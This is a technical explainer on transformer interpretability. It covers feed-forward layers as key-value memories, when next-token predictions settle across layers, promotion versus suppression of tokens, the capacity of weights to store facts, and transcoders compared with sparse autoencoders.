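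The comparison included inactive cells, which can match only by coincidence, so 68% is a low estimate of how often a layer arrives at a token that none of its active cells ranks first. But two cells are enough to produce a mismatch, as in the example, so the 2022 study is better evidence of how many cells contribute. Geva and colleagues measured a cell's contribution as the size of its coefficient times the length of its value. The ten largest contributors, only 0.24% of a layer's cells, typically supplied about 5% of the total, and over 10% in some layers. That is far more than an equal share, but most of what the layer writes still comes from the other cells.

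A layer's summed output is also harder to interpret than the single values that make it up. When annotators looked at the top tokens of whole layer outputs, 39.4% in WikiLM and 46% in GPT-2 fitted some concept, but for many of these the concept was "stop words and punctuation". Without that category, the figures fall to 19.7% and 11.8%, compared with 55.1% and 36.7% for single values. Projecting only a layer's output onto the vocabulary therefore misses much of what its cells encode.

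When at least one cell's top token matched the layer's, the target was a common stop word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens 43% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that single cells may store very common patterns whole, so the model doesn't need to combine cells for them. The idea is reasonable, but the 60% is weaker support than it seems, because stop words make up a large part of English text.

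### How a layer changes the running prediction

In the 2020 study, Geva and colleagues decoded the stream before each feed-forward layer, the layer's own output, and the sum of the two. In the great majority of cases, the sum had the same top token as the stream, even though the layer's output usually had a different one. When the top token changed, it rarely became the layer's. It was usually a "compromise", a token that was top in neither the stream nor the layer's output.

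They also examined 100 random compromises in the last layer. The top token changed to a related word in 34 of them, for example from "gastric" to "stomach", and to a word distant in meaning in the other 66, for example from "people" to "same". So even the last layer makes large corrections as well as small ones.

### When a prediction settles

For roughly a third of the prefixes, the model's final prediction was already the residual stream's top token in the bottom few layers. That share grew quickly from layer 10 onward. The token's probability rose in a similar pattern, so later layers also raise the probability of tokens that already rank first.

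A token that leads at layer 3 could lose the lead at layer 5 and regain it later. A stricter measure is the layer after which the top token never changes, which *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) calls the saturation layer. The paper also applies this definition to lower ranks and argues that the ranks settle in order. In its example, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

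By this measure, the early third is a peculiarity of WikiLM. The 2022 study's layer-by-layer figures add up as follows:

| Model | Settled in the first quarter of layers | Settled only in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLM, 16 layers | 29% | 15% |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 6% | 34% |

Geva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 settles on a prediction later because it spreads the computation over more layers. This can't fully explain the gap, which remains when we compare the models at the same fraction of their depth.

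A token may also lead in early layers only because it is common. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that early layers rank very frequent tokens first, as statistical guesses made with little context, and that later layers revise these guesses heavily. If the next word happens to be "the", the guess is right by luck and the prediction counts as settled early. The same paper finds that models need fewer layers for function words than for content words or recalled facts, so the third of predictions that settle early probably includes many easy words. All these figures depend on decoding early layers with the final unembedding, which Geva and colleagues themselves called a naive assumption.

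When a prediction settles early, a model could skip the remaining layers. Geva and colleagues tested this on WikiLM. They grouped similar values into clusters. Then, for 9,000 examples, they recorded the clusters of the ten values that contributed most at each layer, and whether the prediction had settled by that layer. On a new example, the model stopped at the first layer whose clusters overlapped more with the settled cases than with the unsettled ones. This method gave the same top token as the full model 94.1% of the time and skipped an average of 3.2 of the 16 layers (20%).

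Classifiers trained on the whole stream vector did about as well, with 94.4% accuracy and 18.8% of layers saved. So the identities of ten cells predict saturation roughly as well as the full vector does, though this doesn't show that those cells cause it. The savings would also be smaller in GPT-2. Based on the layer-by-layer figures, a perfect stopping rule would save only 18% of the layers in GPT-2, compared with about 38% in WikiLM.

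### Whether layers promote tokens or veto them

In 2020, Geva and colleagues conjectured that compromises come from a veto. On this view, the layer pushes down the leading token, and the probability moves to one of the runners-up. Their 2022 study reached a different conclusion, that feed-forward layers work mainly by promotion. It used 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text, WikiLM and the 24-layer GPT-2, and it compared two kinds of event:

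- In a saturation event, a feed-forward layer lifts the token that the model will finally predict into first place, and it stays there.
- In an elimination event, a feed-forward layer drops the leading token behind others. For each example, the study used the layer where the leader fell furthest.

One update can produce both a saturation event and an elimination event. In the study's illustration, an update changes the ranking from "cow, cat, dog, goat, horse, bear" to "dog, cat, goat, horse, cow, bear". The rise of "dog" from third to first is a saturation event if "dog" stays first, and the fall of "cow" from first to fifth is an elimination event.

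For each event, Geva and colleagues took the layer's ten largest contributors and computed the score each one gave the token, including its coefficient. These are the highest, mean and lowest of the ten scores, averaged over all events:

| Model | Event | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | saturation | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
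| WikiLM | elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

In GPT-2, a few cells strongly raise the score of a token that takes the lead, while a token that loses the lead gets pushes up and down that nearly cancel. The losing token seems to fall because another token overtakes it, as "coffee" did when cell A promoted "tea". If layers eliminated tokens by lowering their scores, the average push on those tokens should be clearly negative.

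The case is weaker for WikiLM, where promoted tokens also have a mean score close to zero. WikiLM is the model that prompted the veto conjecture, so the 2022 results don't clearly refute it there. The test also leaves out most of each layer. Ten random cells gave GPT-2's promoted tokens a mean score of 0.01. At that mean, 4,000 cells would add about 40 to the logit, while the ten largest contributors, with a mean of 1.3, add 13. The 0.01 is rounded, so the 40 could be off by half, but even then the ten dominant cells may not decide the outcome.

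There is also a conceptual problem with counting a positive score as promotion and a negative one as a veto. Softmax ignores any amount that a layer adds to every logit, so the zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the stream gives "tea" a logit of 5, "soup" 4 and "coffee" 0. One layer adds 0, 3 and 4 to these logits, and another adds −4, −1 and 0:

| Token | Stream | First layer adds | Total | Second layer adds | Total |
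|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 5 | 0 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| soup | 4 | 3 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| coffee | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two layers produce identical probabilities because every logit in the second case is exactly 4 lower, even though the first layer appears to promote "soup" and "coffee" and the second appears to veto "tea". Both also produce a compromise, since "soup" wins while "tea" scores highest in the stream and "coffee" scores highest in the layer's output. Counting compromises therefore can't show whether a layer promotes or vetoes tokens. However, a cell can raise a few tokens well above the rest of the vocabulary or push a few well below it, and adding a constant to all its scores doesn't change which of these it does.

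### What changes in the last layers

Even in the 2022 study, promotion did not hold in the last layers. Geva and colleagues broke down the leading token's scores by layer and found that mean scores stayed at or above zero until layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of WikiLM. In those layers, some of the largest contributors gave the leading token strongly negative scores.

Geva and colleagues traced the most extreme scores, both positive and negative, to a small share of the values (1.7% in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM). Some of these values promote common tokens and occur at every depth. Others promote rare, unlikely tokens and occur in the upper layers. The extreme values were mostly active on very short inputs or where the next token was obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that the values for rare tokens pass the prediction along without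 changing its top tokens. This is possible if the leading candidates all get similar negative scores, because the differences between them then barely change. The negative scores would then change the model's confidence but not its top choice, much like the confidence-regulating cells that Stolfo and colleagues later described.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same change in 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It classified cells by the shape of their vocabulary scores, which avoids the zero-point problem. A prediction neuron gives a few tokens extremely high scores, and a suppression neuron gives a few tokens extremely low ones. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the network, are most common at roughly 85% of its depth, and then become rarer. Suppression neurons outnumber them in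 the final layers.

On this evidence, the veto conjecture and the promotion account could each hold for a different part of the network. The counts are harder to interpret for the Llama and Qwen models in the sample, because a suppression neuron in their gated layers promotes the tokens it would otherwise suppress when its coefficient is negative.

Lad and colleagues fit these counts into a hypothesis of four stages:

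1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Middle layers build up features of the text, with little progress toward a prediction.
3. Later layers turn those features into candidate next tokens, with many cells contributing to each.
4. The last layers sharpen the distribution by removing what is no longer relevant.

Several experiments support parts of this. One tested the second stage by training a simple classifier on the stream to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The classifier was most accurate in the middle layers, where a lens still showed a very uncertain prediction. So the stream held the word's meaning well before the model had used it to choose a next token.

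To study the third stage, researchers trained classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used a group of prediction neurons were more accurate than those that used any single neuron, and sometimes more accurate than the model's own prediction. The information was therefore spread over many neurons, which is consistent with the sum in the worked example. The most informative individual neurons were suppression neurons.

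They also deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer or, in some models, the last. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The order of the layers wouldn't matter if no layer's output depended on what the others added, so the middle layers apparently depend little on their immediate neighbours.

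To test the fourth stage, Lad and colleagues repeated each layer once in a block of five. Repeating layers in the second half of a network made its final distribution more concentrated, and repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark results. This is good evidence that late layers sharpen the prediction, but the repeated layers include attention and every kind of cell, so the experiment doesn't show that suppression neurons are responsible. Lad and colleagues say that the stage boundaries are approximate, that stages can overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may follow a different path.

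### Late suppression of correct answers

Sharpening a prediction helps only if the right token is already the leading candidate. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that late layers sometimes override a correct answer that the model has already computed. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

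Yet a linear classifier trained on the stream at the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information gets lost on the way. Datta and colleagues then used a lens to track the gap between the probability of the model's wrong answer and that of the correct one. They report how much each late component widened this gap:

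| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last feed-forward layer | 4% | negligible |
| Last attention layer | 9% | 0.2% |
| Last feed-forward layer | 8% | 7.5% |

Datta and colleagues mainly blame the last feed-forward layer. Their figures support this for Llama, but in Qwen the last attention layer contributes slightly more.

"Suppression" may also be the wrong word, because the gap widens whether the correct answer loses probability or the wrong answer gains it. A last layer that promotes "1" on every prompt would produce the result for Qwen without specifically acting against the correct count. The measurements also come only from prompts the models got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. Since late layers make the whole distribution more concentrated, even a slight earlier preference for the wrong token would become a wide gap there. Measuring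 the same gap on prompts the models got right would show whether the last layer acts against correct answers or amplifies whichever answer is ahead.

Datta and colleagues looked for further support with activation patching. They ran the model on pairs of prompts with different correct counts, copied internal activations from the first run into the second, and checked whether the first prompt's answer became more likely. Copying the activation of one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B made that answer less likely, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. They place this head in the final layer and label it layer 32, but Lad and colleagues list the model as having 36 layers. Because the result concerns an attention head, it supports Datta and colleagues' claim about attention in Qwen, but the evidence for their claim about feed-forward layers still comes mainly from the lens.

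## How many associations the weights can hold

A feed-forward layer could store one fact per cell, but this would waste weights. Each cell has $2d$ weights, so with $d = 1{,}000$ each fact would use 2,000 weights. Yet picking one answer from a million takes only 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. Facts need far fewer weights if they share them, and a single matrix is enough to show how.

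### One matrix as a memory

Without its non-linearity, a memory cell turns an input $x$ into $(k \cdot x)\,v$. The outer product $vk^{\top}$ does the same. With vectors now written as columns, it is the matrix with the entry $v_a k_b$ in row $a$ and column $b$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives $v$ scaled by $k \cdot x$. To store many pairs, one adds up their outer products:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad Wk_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\,v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

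If the keys have length 1, the first term is the stored value. The remaining sum is interference from the other values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with $k_j$. This is a linear associative memory, also called a Hebbian memory. Methods for editing a model's facts use the same algebra. Here a key is the vector of a stored input, which need not be the input weights of any one cell.

Suppose the matrix should map "capital of France" to "Paris", with value $(1, 1)$, and "capital of Japan" to "Tokyo", with value $(1, -1)$. If the keys are the orthogonal vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, then

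$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the France key returns exactly $(1, 1)$. Now let the Japan key be $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has a dot product of 0.6 with the France key. The France key then returns $(1.6, 0.4)$, which is "Paris" plus 0.6 times "Tokyo". Its dot product with "Paris" is 2.0 and with "Tokyo" 1.2, so the right answer still wins, but the gap has shrunk from 2 to 0.8.

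Adding a third pair can make the memory return the wrong capital. Let "largest city of Japan" have the key $(0.6, -0.8)$ and the value "Tokyo". This key also overlaps with the France key by 0.6, so the France key now returns "Paris" plus 1.2 times "Tokyo". "Tokyo" then scores 2.4 and "Paris" scores 2.0, so the memory returns "Tokyo".

### Nearly orthogonal directions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ orthogonal keys. But the keys in a language model can overlap a little, because the right token only has to get the highest score, not an exact value. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions that are orthogonal to within a fixed tolerance can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 in magnitude.

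In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a mention of a particular person. Superposition would explain why many cells respond to several unrelated things.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear version never represented more features than it had dimensions. Its loss behaves like

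$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert r_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(r_i \cdot r_j)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $I_i$ its importance. Representing another feature lowers the first sum, but once the dimensions run out, the overlaps raise the second by at least as much.

ReLU changes this balance because it can remove interference. Suppose five unit vectors, one for each feature, point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of 0.31, and the other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1 and the network subtracts 0.31 from each dot product before applying ReLU, the active feature's output is 0.69 and the other four outputs are zero.

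This fails if two non-neighbouring features are active together. Each then gets $1 - 0.81 - 0.31$, which is negative, while the inactive feature between them gets $0.31 + 0.31 - 0.31 = 0.31$. The output contains only a feature that was absent from the input. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, two or more are active on 8% of inputs, so the network gains more from the extra features than it loses to such errors. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

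### How storage grows with the number of weights

A $d$ by $d$ matrix can hold more pairs than it has dimensions if the keys and values are random unit vectors. When the matrix is given the key $k_j$, each other stored pair adds $(k_i \cdot k_j)(v_i \cdot u)$ to the score of a wrong answer $u$. Both factors are typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so their product is about $1/d$. The signs are random, so $N$ such terms add up to roughly $\sqrt{N}/d$, while the right answer has a score of 1. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 pairs, ten times as many pairs as dimensions, the interference is about 0.1. It would match the right answer's score only at around $d^2$, or a million pairs.

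Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the number of pairs the weights can store grows in proportion to $d^2$, the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. These factors arise because the right answer must score higher than every wrong one for every key, even in the worst case. The theorem assumes that the vectors are random and fixed, and that no two inputs have the same answer. If many inputs share answers, capacity can fall to about $d$, because interference from those inputs builds up along one direction, as it did for "Tokyo". This is a serious restriction for real facts, since thousands of people were born in the same city.

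A non-linearity helps in two ways. Without one, a feed-forward layer reduces to a single $d$ by $d$ matrix however many cells it has, so extra cells add no capacity. With one, Nichani and colleagues show that a layer of $m$ cells can store a number of pairs proportional to $md$, again apart from logarithms. Their construction approximates

$$F(x) \approx \sum_i (k_i \cdot x)^p\, v_i$$

and raising the overlaps to a power $p$ shrinks the small ones much more than the large ones. In the failed example, $p = 2$ turns each overlap of 0.6 into 0.36. The France key returns "Paris" plus 0.72 times "Tokyo", the scores become 2.0 and 1.44, and the memory is right again.

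To produce this sum, each cell holds a little of every fact instead of a single pattern. Nichani and colleagues choose each cell's input weights at random, then set the cell's value to a weighted sum of the answers to all the stored facts. The weight on each answer depends on the cell's input weights and that fact's key. No cell is dedicated to France, and an analyst who looked at one cell's top tokens would find an arbitrary mixture.

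They also designed a recall task in which a prompt hides a subject token and a relation token among noise tokens, and the model has to produce the matching answer. They constructed two kinds of one-layer transformer that solve it. In one, attention finds the subject and the relation and passes on the sum of their vectors, which the feed-forward layer maps to an answer. The other has no feed-forward layer and stores the facts in the value and output matrices of its attention heads. Both need a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts. Trained models could also mix the two methods. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, more attention weights could make up for fewer feed-forward weights, as long as attention had enough weights to find the two relevant tokens. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models store facts in this way.

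### Fact-storing layers built by formula

Logarithmic factors can be enormous. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, compared the weights that different constructions need for $F$ facts with $F$ possible answers:

| Construction | Weights needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| As many cells as facts | $dF$ |
| Nichani and colleagues | $F \log^{12} F$ |
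| Dugan and colleagues | $F \log F / \rho^2$ |
| Theoretical minimum | $F \log F$ |

For a million facts, $\log F$ is about 14, and its eleventh power is in the trillions. The guarantee in the second row is therefore far too loose to explain the efficiency of a real model. In practice, the construction needs far fewer weights than its guarantee allows, but still 5 to 150 times as many as the construction by Dugan and colleagues.

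Dugan and colleagues use fewer weights by compressing the answers. Most of their layer maps each key to a short code of about $\log F / \rho^2$ numbers, and a final matrix expands the code into a full vector that scores highest with the right answer. Here $\rho$, which they call decodability, measures how well separated the answer vectors are. If they are tightly clustered, $\rho$ is small and the codes have to be longer. $\rho$ also predicted how large a layer trained by gradient descent had to be, with $R^2$ above 0.97, so the geometry of the answers seems to matter for learned storage as well. The construction accounts for how storage grows with size, but the trained layers needed about 20 times fewer weights than the constructed ones, so training evidently finds a more efficient solution.

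In a transformer, the layer must also cope with imprecise keys, because attention mixes in some of the surrounding text. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, therefore studied the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one. For random keys and values, their own construction guarantees a smallest margin of

$$\gamma_{\min} \geq 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

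for some constant $C$. This has the same form as the estimate for a single matrix, with $md$ in place of $d^2$ and a logarithm for the worst case. They put layers of increasing width into a one-layer transformer with frozen attention. The layers stored every fact as soon as the smallest margin was positive, but the transformer recalled them reliably only once the margin was well above zero. Capacity measured on exact keys therefore overstates what a model can use. Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off: transforming the answer vectors to spread them out let a smaller layer hold the facts, but made its output more sensitive to small changes in the key.

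Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward layer is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of its inputs and outputs, after a suitable transformation of its cell activations. Like the older result for linear layers, this result gives little evidence about what training has stored, because with enough varied inputs, the proof also works for a layer with random weights.

### Bits per parameter

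Theory predicts a roughly constant number of bits per weight but doesn't give its value. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured it by training GPT-2-style models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, which comes to 47.6 bits per person. They calculated how much a model had learned from its loss on the names and attribute values alone. For example, there are 200 possible birth cities, so a city carries 7.6 bits. If a model gives the right city a probability of one half, its loss is 1 bit, so they count 6.6 bits as learned.

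The best models stored 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3, across sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters. This took 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different wording. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 did not change capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

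Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without feed-forward layers, and these still came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. After 100 exposures, leaving out the layers lowered capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. So feed-forward layers help a model store facts from fewer exposures. But attention can hold facts too, as the theory of Nichani and colleagues predicts, so a model's total capacity is not evidence that its facts are in the feed-forward layers.

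Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity, 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. A model's probabilities can be used to encode a string in fewer bits, and the reduction counts as memorised. If the code takes 100 bits, the model has memorised 604. They summed this over all strings, enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising, and took the maximum as the model's capacity. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the additional bits in each weight stored nothing.

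Morris and colleagues call their figure a slightly larger estimate than the earlier one, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) calls it a refinement. But the two studies measured different things:

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | biographies in English | random tokens |
| What counts | names and attribute values | every token |
| What earns no credit | sentence structure and wording | nothing |
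| Training | 1,000 exposures per fact | one million steps for any dataset size |
| Bits per parameter | about 2 | about 3.6 |

A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and how to connect a name with a birthday in whatever wording the two appear, which uses weights but adds nothing to the count. The amount of training matters too. A million steps of 2,048 strings each repeat a dataset of 4 million strings about 500 times and one of 8 million about 250 times. One of Morris and colleagues' models memorised only about 80% as much on the first dataset, and 55% as much on the second, as it did on smaller ones. They expect that longer training would have raised both totals.

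The 3.6 figure does not hold for all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same method with another family of small transformers and got 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied a similar measure to adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen pretrained model, and found at least 2 bits per adapter parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a smaller Qwen model, the result for the largest dataset was zero. The adapter had still learned something, since the average code for unseen random strings shrank from 1,068 bits to about 840, but the measure counts only savings below 704 bits.

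### Synthetic facts and natural text

Researchers can count the bits in synthetic facts because the facts are independent. For example, an invented person's birthday can't be inferred from their university. Real facts are connected. Someone born in Osaka probably speaks Japanese, so a model can infer the language without storing it separately. On ordinary web text, Morris and colleagues found that memorisation of individual passages declined once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, while prediction of unseen text improved. When the datasets were large and had no duplicates, their models completed training passages word for word about as often as passages they had never seen, so a correct completion in that case is not evidence of a stored association.

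Real training data also repeats facts unevenly and mixes them with text that contains none. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by mixing one part biographies with seven parts junk. Capacity for the useful facts, at 100 exposures each, fell by a factor of 20. It fell by only a factor of 2 when each useful passage began with a special token, much as a website's name might mark a source in real data, because the models learned to favor the marked passages when storing facts.

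Estimates of how many parameters a model would need to store real-world knowledge therefore vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. These estimates don't directly conflict, because they assume different sets of facts and different amounts of training. The lower one, however, depends on how much knowledge the 20.5 billion words in Wikipedia and the textbooks contain. Allen-Zhu and Li believe the amount is under 14 billion bits, but they did not measure it.

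## Whether the unit to interpret is the single cell or a learned feature

In the theoretical construction by Nichani and colleagues, every cell stores a little of every fact, so no cell's value means anything by itself. Trained models are probably less extreme, but many of their cells respond to several unrelated patterns, which researchers call polysemanticity. A list of the texts that activate such a cell most strongly may show only one of its meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found signs of this in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, using an automated test of how distinguishable a unit's activating texts are. Single cells did about as well as units learned by a second network on the texts that activated them most strongly, but noticeably worse on texts from the whole range of activations.

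The usual response is to interpret the units learned by a second network, called "features", instead of single cells, in the hope that each feature has only one meaning. If the model stores its features in superposition, there are more features than cells, so the second network has to be wider than the layer it describes. However, the second network only approximates that layer.

### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

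A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a vector from the model, such as a feed-forward layer's output, as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set. It can show what a layer wrote, but not how the layer computed it. Finding which inputs led to a given feature would still require going through all the layer's cells.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a network to imitate the computation instead. A transcoder takes the feed-forward layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output:

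$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the key of unit $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its value. A transcoder therefore has the same form as an ungated feed-forward layer, but it is much wider and only a few of its units are active at a time. The Qwen-3 transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 units per layer. During training the language model stays frozen, and the transcoder's weights change to minimise

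$$\lVert FF(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the output, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most units to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active units and a worse imitation.

The penalty makes the transcoder understate contributions and drop small ones entirely. Suppose the transcoder has one unit, whose value has length 1, and the real layer writes 3 times that value. The loss is $(3 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $z$ is the unit's activation, and it is lowest at $z = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the activation is 2.5 instead of 3. If the real layer writes only 0.4 times the value, the best activation for the same $\lambda$ is zero.

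Transcoders let researchers read connections between layers from the weights. Along the direct path at one token position, unit $i$ of an earlier transcoder adds $z_i\,(v_i \cdot k_j)$ to the input of unit $j$ in a later one, and only $z_i$ depends on the text. With sparse autoencoders, the path runs through the original cells and their non-linearity, so the strength of the connection varies with the input.

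Dunefsky and colleagues used this to work out what a unit in GPT-2 responds to without reading any text that activates it. They traced its inputs back to units in the first layer and took the dot product of those units' keys with every token embedding. The first-layer units responded to semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years, so the researchers guessed that the original unit responds to semicolons between citations in brackets. The text that activated it most strongly confirmed the guess. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a human rater found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder units and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder units.

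### What the approximation loses

In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the transcoder that Ye and colleagues tested explains 64% of the variance in the layer's output. The errors compound if transcoders replace every layer at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model, and its best version predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original model was at least 80% confident, and prompts where it was wrong.

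That version was a cross-layer transcoder, with up to 10 million units in total. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one, so the imitated output of layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \leq l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

where $a^{l'}$ holds the activations of the units that read at layer $l'$. This matched the model's predictions more often than separate transcoders for each layer did. It also gives simpler explanations, because one unit can replace a chain of similar units in successive layers.

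The same freedom can hide steps in the model's computation. Suppose a model computes in layer 3 that Dallas is in Texas, and in layer 10 that the capital of Texas is Austin. A cross-layer transcoder could have a unit that responds to Dallas in layer 3 and writes "Austin" directly into the output of layer 10. This would imitate the model accurately but leave the Texas step out of the explanation.

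To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever the transcoder missed as separate "error nodes" and freeze the attention weights and normalisation. The corrected version reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt, but the error nodes are unexplained. They also warn that the corrected version may use different mechanisms from the original model. To test this, they perturbed individual features in the original model and found that the effects mostly agreed with their graphs.

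### Cells and learned features on the same tests

If learned features come with these errors, they should at least be easier to interpret than the original cells. Ye and colleagues checked this with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders, on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. Four of the tests work as follows:

- Sparse probing selects the few units whose activity differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on them. The score is its accuracy on new texts.
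- Absorption measures how far a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is split among several units. Lower is better.
- In automatic description, a language model describes a unit from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts do so.
- Cue removal switches off the 20 units most closely tied to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.

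These are the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | All cells | Top 10 cells | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Cells of a random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |
| Sparse probing | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Absorption | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Automatic description | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
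| Cue removal | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that learned features have only a limited advantage, and the results for the other models are similar. They note that the methods differ by much less than the uncertainty, which is about ±0.16 for sparse probing. But part of that uncertainty comes from differences in difficulty between datasets. A harder dataset should lower every method's score, so comparing the methods on each dataset separately would be a more sensitive test.

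The last column is a problem for both sides. The random model's cells were never trained, so they can't have learned anything about sentiment, yet probing them gives 0.798. In both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the random model scored higher than the trained model's top 10 cells. Random weights still pass on information about which words are in the text, and among 9,216 random cells, a few will happen to correlate with almost any property. Sparse probing therefore shows that a unit's activity carries information about a property, which is much weaker evidence than showing that the unit represents it.

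The difference between cells and learned features also looks larger when both are compared with an untrained network. On sparse probing, trained cells score 0.029 higher than the untrained network's cells, while the transcoder scores 0.056 higher, nearly twice the margin. On automatic description, the margins are 0.031 and 0.111. The raw scores look similar partly because the untrained network already achieves most of each score.

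A random layer gets a nearly perfect (very low) absorption score, so a low score doesn't require well-organised concepts. In the automatic description test, as Ye and colleagues describe it, exactly two of the 14 texts activate the unit, so a judge that called all of them inactive would be right 86% of the time, which is better than any method in the table. The scores may still be useful for ranking methods, but a score of 0.79 doesn't mean that the descriptions are good.

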